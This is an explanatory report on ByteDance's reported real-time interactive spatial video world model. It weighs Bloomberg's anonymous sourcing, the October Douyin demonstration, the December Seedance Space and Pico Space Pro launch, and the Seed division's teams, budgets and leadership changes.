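# ByteDance's real-time spatial video model and Zhang Yiming's part in it

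## What did Bloomberg report about ByteDance's model?

On September 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was preparing an AI model for real-time spatial video. The model would generate a three-dimensional virtual world while the user is in it, and the world would respond to what the user says or does. Ordinary video generators, by contrast, produce a clip to watch. Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was "personally overseeing" the work and that the model could launch as soon as October.

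ByteDance showed a world of this kind in October, on a programme on its video app Douyin. 梦瑶 (2026) noted in *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了。。。*, an article for the tech outlet QbitAI, that the model behind it had not been released, and it was still unreleased in early December. Lignel (2026) reported in *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* that the company launched Seedance Space, which generates 180-degree 3D video for a new headset, on December 2. ByteDance has not presented it as the interactive model that Bloomberg described.

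### The company and its products

Zhang founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012 with Liang Rubo. The company is best known for two short-video apps, TikTok and, in China, Douyin. Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and Liang succeeded him, so Zhang's involvement in a single AI project was itself newsworthy.

Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, builds the company's main models. These include Seedance, a family of video generators that independent film studios and online creators use, and the models behind Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. ByteDance also owns Pico, a virtual-reality headset maker it bought in 2021.

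### From a clip to a world

Imagine a video of a walk through an old town, seen through the eyes of the person walking. At the bakery the street forks.

When a model generates finished clips, the user describes the walk, waits, and receives a file. Seedance 2.5, the current version, works this way. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), it makes up to 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass and can draw on up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips supplied by the user. The user can extend or edit the result afterwards. But if the clip turns left at the bakery and the viewer wanted to go right, the model has to generate new footage.

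A real-time model generates the walk as fast as the viewer watches it. When the viewer reaches the bakery, the model has not yet generated the street beyond, so an instruction can still change it. The video is interactive only if the model also accepts input while it runs. *Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu Technology that does this for digital characters. The user can speak at any moment to steer the character, and the video continues from there.

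An interactive world must also respond to the viewer. When the viewer presses a key or turns their head, the view of the street should turn by the matching amount. If they then look back, the bakery should still be there, on the same side of the road. The Chinese commentary outlet 字母榜 (Zimubang) explained the difference in *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026) with the example of a character turning left. An older video model can only generate a new clip of the turn, while in an interactive world the user steers with the keyboard and the model has to work out what happens to the camera, the character and the objects around them. 梦瑶 gave the example of a cup. Video generators can now fairly easily keep a cup looking the same from one image to the next, but if the user picks it up or knocks it off the table, the model has to keep track of where it is and predict how it falls.

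A model that makes such predictions is called a world model. KrASIA's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* defines world models broadly, as systems "designed to understand and simulate physical or digital environments", which covers software for training robots as well as games. The kind discussed here shows its predictions as video. Bloomberg compared ByteDance's project to Google's Genie, the best-known example of this kind.

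Frame rate and latency both measure how fast such a system works. Frame rate is the number of new images per second, so at 20 frames per second a new image appears every 0.05 seconds. Latency is the delay between an input and its visible effect. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A video call, for example, can have a smooth picture but a half-second lag. A latency figure may cover only the time the model takes to compute an image, or it may also include the time it takes for the user's command to reach a data centre and for the picture to return to the screen.

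### The claims and who made them

The Malaysian newspaper The Star carried Bloomberg's text under the title *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*. Bloomberg attributed most of its statements to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the information was private. It did not say how many there were or whether they worked at ByteDance. A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

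| Claim | Attribution in Bloomberg's text |
|---|---|
| Zhang personally oversees the development, coordinates business units and puts AI resources and computing capacity behind it | Unnamed people |
| The launch could come as soon as October | Unnamed people; one of them added that the timing was uncertain and plans might change |
| The model builds on Seedance | Unnamed people |
| Users could create interactive virtual worlds for live streams, short dramas and games | Unnamed people |
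| The model would link ByteDance's AI and cloud computing with its content platforms and Pico's hardware | Unnamed people, describing Zhang's view |
| The worlds would respond to Pico users' voices or movements | None |
| The model delivers 20 frames per second with a latency of about 0.05 seconds | One unnamed person |
| Generation would take place in the cloud, so that headsets could be simpler and cheaper | None |

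The outline of the project is the best-supported part of Bloomberg's report. Several people described a system that builds on Seedance and lets users create interactive worlds, and they named the same three uses, all of them entertainment. Short dramas are serials made for phones, with episodes of a minute or two, and are very popular in China. Bloomberg also mentions robotics and autonomous systems in its opening sentence, but as applications of the field in general. None of its sources described plans to use this model for robots.

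Bloomberg gave no source for its claims that the model "aims to" generate responsive worlds and "seeks to" lower the cost of virtual reality, which makes them harder to judge. Both are worded as intentions, and they may come from the same people as the attributed claims, from documents, or from the reporters' own understanding of the plan. The attributed claims give them some support. If Zhang wants the model to tie cloud computing to Pico's hardware, as the sources said, a headset that shows worlds generated in a data centre is the obvious arrangement. The attributed claims don't support the detail that users would control the world by voice or movement. Bloomberg also didn't explain which movements it meant, though turning the head, walking across a room and waving a hand place very different demands on a model.

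The speed figures are the most precise claim in the story but among the weakest, because they rest on one person and Bloomberg didn't give the resolution, the hardware or what the latency includes. Twenty images per second is one image every 0.05 seconds, which is also the latency the source gave, so both figures may describe the time the model needs for a single image. In that case, the latency figure leaves out the network, and a headset wearer would notice a longer delay.

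The technology site TNW wrote in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* that the model would render worlds "in the cloud at roughly 50 milliseconds of latency". This combined two separate Bloomberg statements, one about speed from a single source and one about the cloud with no source. Together they read like a measurement of the whole trip from headset to data centre and back, which nobody had reported.

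Bloomberg gave the release date as "as soon as" October, meaning October at the earliest, and one of its sources said the plan could change. If the model was not released that month, that is very weak evidence against the rest of Bloomberg's account.

Bloomberg reported that Zhang was overseeing the project, which is less than leading it, but later versions strengthened the wording. Its sources described him coordinating business units and steering computing capacity towards the project, which a founder can do without directing the research, and Seed has its own head, Wu Yonghui. The website Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) kept the weaker verb in the text of *字节跳动新AI模型曝光* (2026) but described Zhang as personally in charge in the full headline. Two days after Bloomberg's story, 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026) described Zhang as "personally leading" ByteDance's AI staff towards world models. Neither outlet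 gave a source for the stronger claim.

### Did anyone confirm it?

Several Chinese outlets covered the model within two days, and one appeared to have done its own reporting. Phoenix Tech published first, at 21:52 Beijing time on September 7, and credited Bloomberg. At 11:02 the next morning, the financial news service Cailian Press carried an item from STAR Market Daily, a newspaper that covers Shanghai's technology stock market. 财联社's *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026) said the newspaper's reporter had "learned" of ByteDance's plans and did not mention Bloomberg.

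That phrase probably does not refer to a second source. The reporter cited nobody, not even an unnamed insider, and every fact in the item had already appeared in Bloomberg's story. The sentence about Seedance and its three uses matches, almost word for word, the translation of Bloomberg's story that 凤凰网科技 published the evening before. The item also leaves out Zhang's role, the speed figures and the launch date, the points where a second source would have been most useful.

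The other versions add no reporting of their own. Caijing's website ran the same item that afternoon and credited Cailian Press (财经网, *字节将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型*, 2026). TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, credited Bloomberg alone. 字母榜 attributed the frame rate, the latency and Zhang's coordinating role to "insiders", again without mentioning Bloomberg. TNW said it had not verified the account.

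Earlier reporting supports the general picture. In June the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, citing several people close to Seed, reported that increased investment in world models was one of ByteDance's four priorities for the year. KrASIA, 36Kr's English edition, described the field as a gap in the company's range. According to TNW's summary of that reporting, ByteDance planned to release at least one world model by the end of 2026 and measure it against Genie. The Information, an American technology publication, had reported in 2025 that ByteDance was working on such models. There was therefore good reason, before Bloomberg's story, to think that ByteDance had a world-model programme and a deadline, but the speed figures and the October date came only from Bloomberg's sources.

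A delay to Pico's next headset also fits the story, though it proves little. On August 24, Pico postponed the launch from September 2 to the fourth quarter, as 李 (2026) recounted in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*, an article for the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily. The company said that final testing had revealed an exciting new opportunity and that it wanted time for a major software upgrade. Pico did not say what the opportunity was. It could have been the interactive model, the 3D video generator that eventually came out with the headset, or something else.

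The same article, published on September 9, contains the only known objection to the story from someone with apparent inside knowledge. 李 wrote that ByteDance had not officially responded and that, according to a person familiar with the matter, some of the market rumours were untrue. 李 did not identify the person or specify which rumours were wrong. The remark directly follows a summary of the news about the spatial video model, so it probably refers to some part of that news, perhaps the launch date, the speed, Zhang's role or a detail that had changed in the retelling.

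The person probably wasn't disputing the whole project. The word "some" suggests a narrower objection, 36Kr had described the programme three months earlier, and ByteDance presented a world model on stage a month later. The objection is as anonymous as Bloomberg's sources and much less specific, so it doesn't refute any particular claim, but it is another reason to be cautious about the details that only one person supplied.

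## Did the model launch in October 2026?

No. ByteDance only demonstrated a world model that month, and by early December it had announced neither a release nor a date.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 31 | ByteDance launches Seedance 2.5, the video generator on which Seedance Space builds |
| August 24 | Pico postpones its Space Pro headset from September 2 to the fourth quarter |
| September 7 | Bloomberg reports on the real-time spatial video model, with a launch "as soon as" October |
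| October 11 | A presenter shows a ByteDance world model on a Douyin programme |
| October 28 | Google releases Genie 4 |
| December 2 | Pico launches the Space Pro in China, and ByteDance launches Seedance Space with it |

### The postponed headset

Pico had planned to present the Space Pro before Bloomberg's story appeared. In August, Road to VR's *Pico’s Vision Pro Competitor Gets Official Name and Debut Date* reported that an event would take place in Beijing in early September. Pico postponed it nine days beforehand, citing the unnamed opportunity from its final tests. According to the official explanation, as summarised in 字母榜's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026), the hardware and software were nearly finished by then.

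After Bloomberg's story, Road to VR's *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google’s Genie* raised the possibility that the model was behind the delay, but reached no conclusion. It also offered a more ordinary explanation, which it labelled as speculation: a global component shortage was driving up the price of memory, storage and reportedly Qualcomm's processors.

The December launch suggests another answer. 字母榜 named two results of the extra three months: ByteDance's assistant Doubao now runs in the headset and can see what the wearer sees, and Seedance Space supplies 3D video. The dates fit Seedance Space well, because ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5 only 24 days before the postponement. A 3D version would have been very new when Pico was running its final tests.

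Pico may have hoped for the interactive model as well. But Seedance Space and Doubao are enough to explain the delay, so the delay is now only weak evidence that the interactive model was nearly ready in the autumn.

### The demonstration on October 11

The public first saw a ByteDance world model on a technology programme that ByteDance's Douyin Group put on as part of a show called 2026美好奇妙夜. Tim, of the Chinese video channel MediaStorm (影视飓风), was the presenter. 梦瑶 published the most detailed account the next day.

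The system first generated a room from a single sentence of text, showing it as a miniature person would see it. Tim then flew around the room on a paper plane, steering with a keyboard and mouse. A spoon appeared on request, and the user was so small that they could use it as a climbing wall. Finally, a door connected the room to outer space. 字母榜 added that the user had drawn the door.

Each of these steps is harder for the system than the one before. During the flight, it has to show the same room from positions that nobody chose in advance. The spoon has to appear while the world is running, without disturbing the rest of the room, and then stay solid and in place while the user climbs it. The door has to let the user pass between two unrelated places. If the system did all this live, it was fully interactive, because the user could change the world as well as look around in it.

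It is unclear whether the room in the demonstration was real. 梦瑶 first described the door as leading out of the room, but later wrote that it connected a real room with outer space. If the room was real, the system must also have reconstructed an existing place, which is a different task from inventing one.

梦瑶 credited the model with 3D scene generation, free exploration, real-time interaction, object editing and the linking of separate spaces. That fairly describes what the audience saw, but it is not a specification, because ByteDance had published no details of the model. 字母榜 made the same point on October 29.

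### What the audience could not see

The audience could see the world but not the hardware running it. The company can use as many processors as it likes for a demonstration, which only has to work for one person, but a product has to work for many people at once at a cost the company can afford.

Delay is also hard to judge from a screen. A viewer would need to see Tim's hand and the picture in the same shot to measure the time between a key press and its effect. ByteDance gave no figures, so the demonstration did not confirm the speed Bloomberg had reported.

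The demonstration may not even have been live. 梦瑶 described a performance at the programme, while 字母榜 wrote that Tim had shown "a video". Both accounts could be right if Tim played a recording for the audience. That would matter because an editor can cut the seconds while the system is computing and join scenes from separate sessions so they look like one.

A team preparing a demonstration can also try many prompts and keep the one that produces a good room. The audience doesn't learn how often the paper plane flew through a wall or the spoon changed shape in rehearsal. A better test would be to fly away from the spoon for several minutes, then return to see whether it is still there. The published accounts don't mention such a test or how long the world lasted.

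The pictures also don't show how the system made them. A video model can generate each new image directly, or AI can build the room and the spoon as 3D objects that ordinary game software then draws. ByteDance has tools for the second method, including its Seed3D model, which turns a single image into a textured 3D object that simulation software can use, according to 字母榜. The two methods could look much the same on a screen, but only the first would be real-time video generation of the kind Bloomberg described.

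### Was this the October launch?

Bloomberg's sources may have had this programme in mind, since they expected something in October and ByteDance showed an audience a world model that month. 梦瑶 called this the model's debut.

When the model debuted, however, ByteDance gave it no public name or price and offered no way to try it. Bloomberg had described a launch, which normally means that at least some customers can use the model. The October date, which was uncertain from the start, therefore probably slipped.

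Tim also may not have been using the reported model. The demonstration strongly resembles it, since both are interactive worlds for entertainment from the same company in the same autumn. But Tim used a keyboard and mouse, and accounts of the programme don't connect the demonstration with Seedance or a Pico headset, both of which were part of Bloomberg's account. ByteDance could have shown an early version of the reported model or a separate project from the same research division.

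Google released Genie 4, its own interactive world model, two and a half weeks after the programme. 字母榜 responded with an article on how ByteDance might catch up. The article ended with a plea for ByteDance to release its model soon because the wait was becoming unbearable.

### What ByteDance launched in December

ByteDance launched Seedance Space on December 2 at the Beijing event where Pico presented the Space Pro. In *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*, 李 (2026) reported from the event that the model builds on Seedance 2.5 and that the company called it the world's first immersive video generation model.

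The model's videos fill the 180 degrees in front of the viewer. It generates one picture for each eye, and the difference between them creates the impression of depth. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026) quoted an official slogan that viewers can generate a video and step right into it. The slogan is best taken figuratively, because Pico's launch text, carried in 雷峰网's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验*, describes the viewer turning to look around but doesn't mention walking through the scene.

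Consumers use the model through an app called PICO Story. Lignel listed three functions from Pico's product page:

- The app can make an immersive scene from one sentence.
- It can turn the user's own footage into a new setting.
- It can convert classic films into immersive versions, with an option for the user to appear beside the stars.

At the launch, Pico also showed an old photograph turned into an immersive video, 字母榜 reported. Professionals get PICO Story Studio, a computer program for generating, editing and previewing videos.

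In all of these cases, the user gives an instruction and receives a video, as with Seedance 2.5, and only the format is new. None of the descriptions includes the viewer steering the scene while it plays.

#### Resolution

The published figures for sharpness seem to conflict. Pico's launch text gives "about 16K equivalent" at the centre of the picture, while ifanr's *「豆包版 Vision Pro」发布，能超越苹果吗？* (2026) gives up to 8K for each eye, or 16K for both.

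The 8K and 16K figures may well describe the same thing. An 8K picture is 7,680 pixels wide, which is about 43 pixels per degree over 180 degrees. A 16K picture is 15,360 pixels wide and would have the same density if it covered all 360 degrees around the viewer. That would be a sensible target, because the headset's displays average 40 pixels per degree and could not show a much sharper picture. This is only a plausible reconstruction, since ByteDance has not published a technical report. According to Lignel, the format concentrates detail towards the centre, so the edges are probably less sharp.

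#### What ByteDance has not disclosed

ByteDance has given no maximum clip length for Seedance Space. ByteDance Seed states 30 seconds for Seedance 2.5, but that figure may not apply to the new model, which has to produce two matching pictures over a much wider view. At the launch, the company used a 20-minute film as an example, but a film that long could be many short clips edited together.

The generation time is also unknown. ByteDance said the 20-minute film would take a fifth as long to make as one made by conventional means, but that comparison covers the whole production, including the work people do, so it can't be used to work out whether a PICO Story user would wait ten seconds or ten minutes for a clip.

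Lignel also found no frame rate, no price for generating video and no access for outside developers' software. ByteDance had not said whether the model runs in the headset, in the separate computing unit that comes with it or in a data centre. This last gap is the biggest obstacle to comparing Seedance Space with the plan Bloomberg reported, because generating video in the cloud was central to that plan.

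#### Availability

For now the model is tied to a headset sold only in China. The headset's introductory price there is 13,499 yuan, or about $2,000, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026). Pico plans to sell it abroad in 2027. In *Pico unveils the Space Pro*, Skarredghost (2026) expected that release early in the year.

Hayden (2026) noted in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year* that it was still unclear which countries would get the headset. Pico usually sells in much of Europe and several Asian markets, and Hayden's list of countries does not include the United States. ByteDance has not said that Seedance Space will come with the headset where it does go on sale.

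### Other things at the launch that look like worlds

Some of what Pico showed on December 2 was interactive and could be taken for the reported model under another name. 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026) reported that users could create 3D apps, small games, objects and immersive scenes from one sentence, and its full headline mentions generating a 3D world.

At least some of this relies on AI to write software. Pico offers a tool called PICO CLI, which lets an AI coding agent build apps for the headset. The Chinese technology outlet 差评 (Chaping) tried it for *真正把头戴设备玩明白的，可能是字节旗下的PICO…* (2026). A colleague of the writer connected the tool to OpenAI's Codex and, with a few sentences of instruction, produced an app that brings up stored information about whatever person or object the wearer is looking at. Once the AI has written the program, the headset runs it like any other app, and no model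 has to generate the surroundings image by image.

Pico also presented recordings that viewers can move around in. The method, called 4D Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a filmed performance as 3D data that changes over time, so a viewer can walk into a concert, according to the launch text that 雷峰网 carried. These recordings let viewers move freely, which Seedance Space appears not to allow, but they are made from camera footage of real events.

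Pico did not use AI for the landscapes that surround the wearer in the headset's immersive mode. According to ifanr, the company stressed that it had filmed them all on location to keep the look of the real world.

### First impressions of the generated video

The early assessments come from invited press, and most of them are about the headset. 智东西 tried the headset in the demonstration area after the event and compared it with Apple's Vision Pro. Its impressions cover weight, comfort, field of view, text sharpness and delay, but not the quality of AI-generated video. 字母榜 wrote that journalists and developers at the event had praised the product, but didn't separate praise for the films from praise for the hardware.

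差评 described the pictures in more detail. A fantasy short drama, 万妖图录, normally watched vertically on a phone, now stretched from straight ahead to both sides. The viewer could follow the main character or look around, and the writer felt a little as if they were sitting in the scene. When characters and special effects filled the view, the writer found the drama far more direct than on a phone.

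This favourable report is believable about the format, but it is weaker evidence about the model. According to 差评, Pico had recruited the makers of such dramas to rework the artwork, camera style and scripts for the 180-degree format. Viewers at the launch so saw selected work by professionals, and someone who types one sentence into PICO Story may get something much rougher. 差评 confirmed that the app in the headset can generate 3D video, but did not describe a clip it had made or say how long one took to generate.

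Pico probably supplied the outlet with a headset before sales began at five in the afternoon on launch day. The outlet had weighed it and measured its pressure on the face in time for an article dated midnight that day. Early access is common and doesn't make the impressions false, but the article is enthusiastic throughout and finds no fault with the generated video.

No independent test of Seedance Space's output was known by early December. Skarredghost, a virtual reality blogger, covered the launch from the livestream and had not worn the headset. Useful tests would come from people who bought the device, chose their own prompts and published failures as well as successes.

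### Is Seedance Space the reported model?

ifanr came close to saying that the model had launched. It wrote that the Space Pro carried a new "world model", as leaks earlier in the year had suggested, and that this model was Seedance Space. It did not identify the leaks. ByteDance itself called Seedance Space an "immersive video generation model".

| | Reported model | October demonstration | Seedance Space |
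|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Yes; 20 frames per second and about 0.05 seconds of latency, from one unnamed person | Appeared to be; no figures | No information on generation speed |
| Interactive | Yes, through the user's voice or movements | Yes, by keyboard and mouse, with objects added on request | Viewer can look around; no source describes the scene responding |
| Spatial | 3D world; no information on separate images for each eye | 3D room that the user can fly through; no information on separate images for each eye | 180-degree video with a separate image for each eye |
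| Runs in the cloud | Yes | No information | No information |
| Headset | Meant to work with Pico headsets | No information | Pico Space Pro |
| Public access | None | None | In China since December 2, with the headset |

Some evidence supports ifanr's reading. Seedance Space builds on Seedance, works with a Pico headset and serves short dramas, and Bloomberg's sources had said the same of the reported model. The term "spatial video" also fits, since people often use it for 3D video with a separate picture for each eye. Bloomberg's sources might have described two projects as one, a generator of 3D films for the headset and an interactive world.

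But Seedance Space and the model Bloomberg described are most likely different models, though they probably share technology. Bloomberg's central claim was that the world responds to the user as it unfolds, which goes well beyond generating 3D films. A latency of 0.05 seconds would be meaningless for a finished video, which takes no input. Two months before the headset came out, ByteDance had also shown a world that appeared to respond in this way, so such a project evidently existed alongside Seedance Space. The day after the launch, 字母榜 described Seedance Space as a product and treated the model running at 20 frames per second as a separate matter that the media had reported.

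Pico seems to want the interactive kind. After the launch, its head, Li Xiaokai (李晓凯), said in an interview reported by 字母榜 that the headset should take people from watching a story from outside to walking into it and interacting with it. Seedance Space gives a much wider view than a phone, but it puts the viewer in front of the story. Interacting with the story would require something like the model in Bloomberg's report.

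The event on December 2 would have been an obvious place to release that model if it had been almost ready in October. The Space Pro was Pico's first new flagship in more than two years. The model's absence suggests a delay of more than a few weeks, though ByteDance may have preferred to launch it separately.

ByteDance's reported deadline for releasing a world model is the end of the year. The company could claim to have met it by calling Seedance Space a world model, as ifanr did. If only an interactive model counts, ByteDance had less than four weeks left as of early December.

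## Who is building it, and why is Zhang Yiming involved?

ByteDance's world models come from Seed, which has about 1,000 people, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. No source has named the team within Seed that is building the reported model. The two candidates are a group that works on 3D worlds for entertainment and the team behind Seedance. Both had the same boss until the autumn, Zhou Chang (周畅), who has since reportedly left to start a company. Zhang has made no known public statement about the model.

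### What Zhang has said, and what others say of him

When Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021, he wrote a farewell letter that named three fields worth exploring, which were virtual reality, the life sciences and scientific computing. 字母榜 quoted him as writing that their effect on people's lives was beginning to show, and that exploring them would mean breaking the inertia of the existing business. ByteDance bought Pico the same year. Caixin magazine reported at the time that Zhang went to the city of Weifang himself to negotiate.

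The letter is in his own words, but his more recent remarks come from internal meetings and were passed on to journalists by other people. In July 2026 he told Seed that it would not rely on distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). He accepted that this might leave Seed's models behind Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek for a while, 第一财经's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026) reported. That month he also praised Seedance as unusual in the market and technically ahead, and encouraged Seed to make distinctive models instead of following the leaders. 字母榜, which reported the praise, noted that he did not explain how Seedance should keep its lead.

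In November, Zhang told the AI staff that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to two news organisations that cited unnamed people. The Chinese outlet The Paper, in a report carried by 第一财经, wrote that he said Seed's models had too little training data compared with their foreign rivals. Bloomberg, as relayed by 杨 (2026) in *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争*, reported the much stronger claim that the data for Seed's language models was smaller by orders of magnitude.

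None of these quoted remarks is about the spatial video model. The only evidence that Zhang coordinates business units and assigns computing power for that project comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

Other evidence suggests that Zhang is heavily involved in AI generally. From late 2023 he often met AI researchers, including doctoral students, according to the business publication LatePost, as cited by 雷峰网. The investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang gave half his time to Seed, according to 钛媒体's *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*. She was using him as an example to urge the head of a robotics company to do less day-to-day management, so the figure is best read as a rough impression. He may also be leading a second project in person. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* mentioned foreign reports that he was in charge of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.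 The world model is therefore probably one of several AI projects that have his attention.

### How Seed organised the work

Zhou helped lead the development of Alibaba's Qwen models before joining ByteDance in 2024 and taking charge of its research on world models. According to KrASIA, people close to Seed told 36Kr that ByteDance at first saw no clear technical route or market for world models and considered it more urgent to get ahead in video.

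In 2025, Seed set up a small research effort on vision-language-action models, which turn what a robot sees and is told into movements. Its two leaders had different ideas about training data. Li Hang, the head of ByteDance's older AI Lab, worked mainly with simulation data, while Wang Wenqian used real-world data.

After the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Seed merged the two robotics groups under Zhou and created a third group for 3D simulation, aimed at games and entertainment. Its leader, Fan Haoqi (范浩奇), also reported to Zhou. Fan had spent seven years at Meta's AI research lab, where he worked on recognising actions in video and learning from images without labels, according to a profile by the Chinese outlet Z Finance, *范浩奇：字节Seed世界模型负责人* (2026). He then led development of BAGEL at ByteDance, an openly available model that both interprets and generates images.

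TNW assigned the reported model to the entertainment track, which fits its three intended uses. But Bloomberg's sources said it builds on Seedance, and KrASIA reported that the Seedance team's own aims for 2026 included "dynamic generation", meaning video whose content and plot the user can change in real time. This is close to what Bloomberg described, especially for short dramas.

36Kr did not explain what "3D simulation" involves. If Fan's group builds its worlds out of 3D objects, a model that generates video is more likely to come from the Seedance team. The two teams may also be working together, with Seedance supplying the pictures and Fan's group supplying the rules for how the world responds.

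### Robots and entertainment

36Kr's sources counted both tracks as work on world models, although they produce different things.

| | Robotics track | Entertainment track |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Vision-language-action models | 3D simulation |
| Leaders named by 36Kr | Li Hang and Wang Wenqian, later under Zhou | Fan Haoqi, under Zhou |
| Product | Movements for a robot | A virtual world for a person to explore |
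| Main requirement | The movement must work in the real world | The world must look convincing and respond to the user |

A robot picking up a cup has to close its hand in the right place with the right force, and if it misjudges the distance by two centimetres, the cup falls. In a game, the same error may go unnoticed as long as the hand and the cup appear to meet, but the picture has to keep up with the person watching.

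The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs develops world models, has made a similar distinction. She divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners, according to 字母AI's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026). Video generators are renderers, which developers optimise to look believable. An engineer could not rely on such a model to design a building.

Work on one track can still be useful to another. Collecting training data with real robots is slow and expensive, so some companies now use Seedance to generate part of it. 字母AI described one that makes extra footage of robots handling objects and another that generates difficult drone maneuvers, such as dodging obstacles. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, has argued that video generation is a very effective route to world models because a model can learn from the huge amount of existing video,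 李 reported.

A former Seed researcher told 36Kr that ByteDance's robots have so far mostly moved goods and handled materials in industry, but the company believes it must also enter the humanoid robot market. In July 2026, DoNews' *字节跳动Seed* summarised a report that the world-model team was exploring self-driving delivery vehicles. ByteDance denied having a self-driving business and said it was only doing research, including on AI for the physical world.

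### Targets and resources

At a staff meeting in early 2026, Wu Yonghui gave Seed until the end of the year to build a world model that matches Google's Genie 3. Wu had joined ByteDance the year before from Google DeepMind, which makes Genie, after serving there as a vice-president of research. Genie 4 has since been released, so a model that matched Genie 3 in December would meet Wu's goal but still be a generation behind.

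Several people told 36Kr that world models received the largest data budget of any of ByteDance's model types. The budget was an eight-figure sum in yuan (10 million to 100 million, or about $1.5 million to $15 million) and had to cover data for robotics, long videos and 3D. One data supplier put the spending at three to four times that of other companies. A supplier may know what its own customers spend but is unlikely to know the value of the data that a company like Google gathers for itself.

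The budget also leaves out computing power and salaries, which probably cost far more. According to Z Finance, Fan's group offered researchers 30% to 50% more than the market rate, or 1.8 to 2.5 million yuan a year. At 1.8 million yuan each, 50 researchers would cost 90 million yuan a year, close to the upper limit of the data budget. Z Finance also reported that a 50-person data-labelling team worked through the Lunar New Year holiday.

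Wu told several internal meetings that ByteDance's world models and its AI for robots had fallen short of expectations, according to a person close to Seed. Another member of the division told 36Kr that, as of early 2026, ByteDance's world model was about 10% behind the world's best in internal tests.

That percentage means little because 36Kr named neither the tasks in the test nor the rival model. Suppose the test gave equal weight to picture quality, response to commands and memory. A model that equalled the leader on the first two and scored 30% lower on memory would be only 10% behind overall, but its users would still turn round on their walk through the old town and find the bakery gone. If the test instead asked people which of two videos they preferred, 10% could mean a slight difference in taste.

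The figure may not refer to the kind of model that Bloomberg described. Fan's group was formed only after the Lunar New Year, so a test in early 2026 could easily have measured the work of the earlier groups, which had concentrated on robotics.

Nearly all of these details come from 36Kr. TNW and 字母榜 repeated its figures, and Z Finance credited the budget to trade media. The only independent confirmation is The Information's 2025 report, which covers just the outline of the programme. Its four sources also said Zhou was overseeing the project.

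### Zhou's departure and Zeng's promotion

Zhou's responsibilities grew for two years, then shrank within months. In July 2025 he took over image and video generation, including Seedance, after the previous head left. By June 2026 he also led the robotics team, because ByteDance expected robotics and world models to share data and technology, according to 字母榜, citing LatePost.

ByteDance reorganised Seed in August (TechNode, *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*, 2026). Zhou had made his name in models that interpret images, but he lost the group working on them to the language-model side of the division. A Seed insider told 36Kr that Zhou had been left with practically no home territory.

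In October, reports emerged that Zhou Chang had left ByteDance. A person close to the company denied this on October 26, according to 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026), and Red Star News (红星新闻) obtained the same denial that day. Five days later, Z Finance reported that he had left to start a company in "physical AI", which covers robots and other machines that act in the real world, with backing from a leading dollar fund. ByteDance had not responded when 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed the report.

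Zhou has probably left. The denial came before Z Finance's report, and no later denial is known. But the articles that treat his departure as a fact mostly rely on Z Finance, and 雷峰网 still described the public accounts as contradictory on December 1. A Seed insider quoted by 钛媒体 also said that Zhou had wanted to leave before, but each time decided two weeks later to stay.

The main beneficiary was Zeng Yan (曾妍), a 29-year-old who joined ByteDance straight from university in 2021. She led Seedance's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. In late 2025, she argued for a version with at least 200 billion parameters, while some colleagues thought 100 billion would be safer. Wu and Zhou backed her, and Seedance 2.0 was a success.

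In November, 钛媒体 reported that she had risen from grade 3-2 in March to 4-2, roughly the level of a senior director, and mentioned rumours that she now led all of Seedance. The promotion may have come slightly earlier, since 凤凰网 had already given her grade as 4-2 on October 31. ByteDance has not confirmed the grade or the title.

It is less clear who now runs the world-model groups. 凤凰网 wrote that Zeng had taken on more of Zhou's work during the second half of the year, but that a TikTok team employee might take over after Zhou's departure. If the Seedance team is building the reported model, the change may matter little, because Zeng already knew the technology. It would affect Fan's group more, because that group lost the manager who connected it with Seedance and robotics about two months before its deadline.

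### The $30 billion loan

Around the time of Bloomberg's story, ByteDance also borrowed $29.6 billion from a group of nearly 30 banks led by Citigroup and JPMorgan, 字母榜 reported. The loan runs for three years, with an option to extend it to five, and ByteDance put up no collateral. The company's previous large foreign loan, in 2024, was for $10.8 billion. TNW, citing Bloomberg, rounded the new loan to $30 billion and added that ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion on AI.

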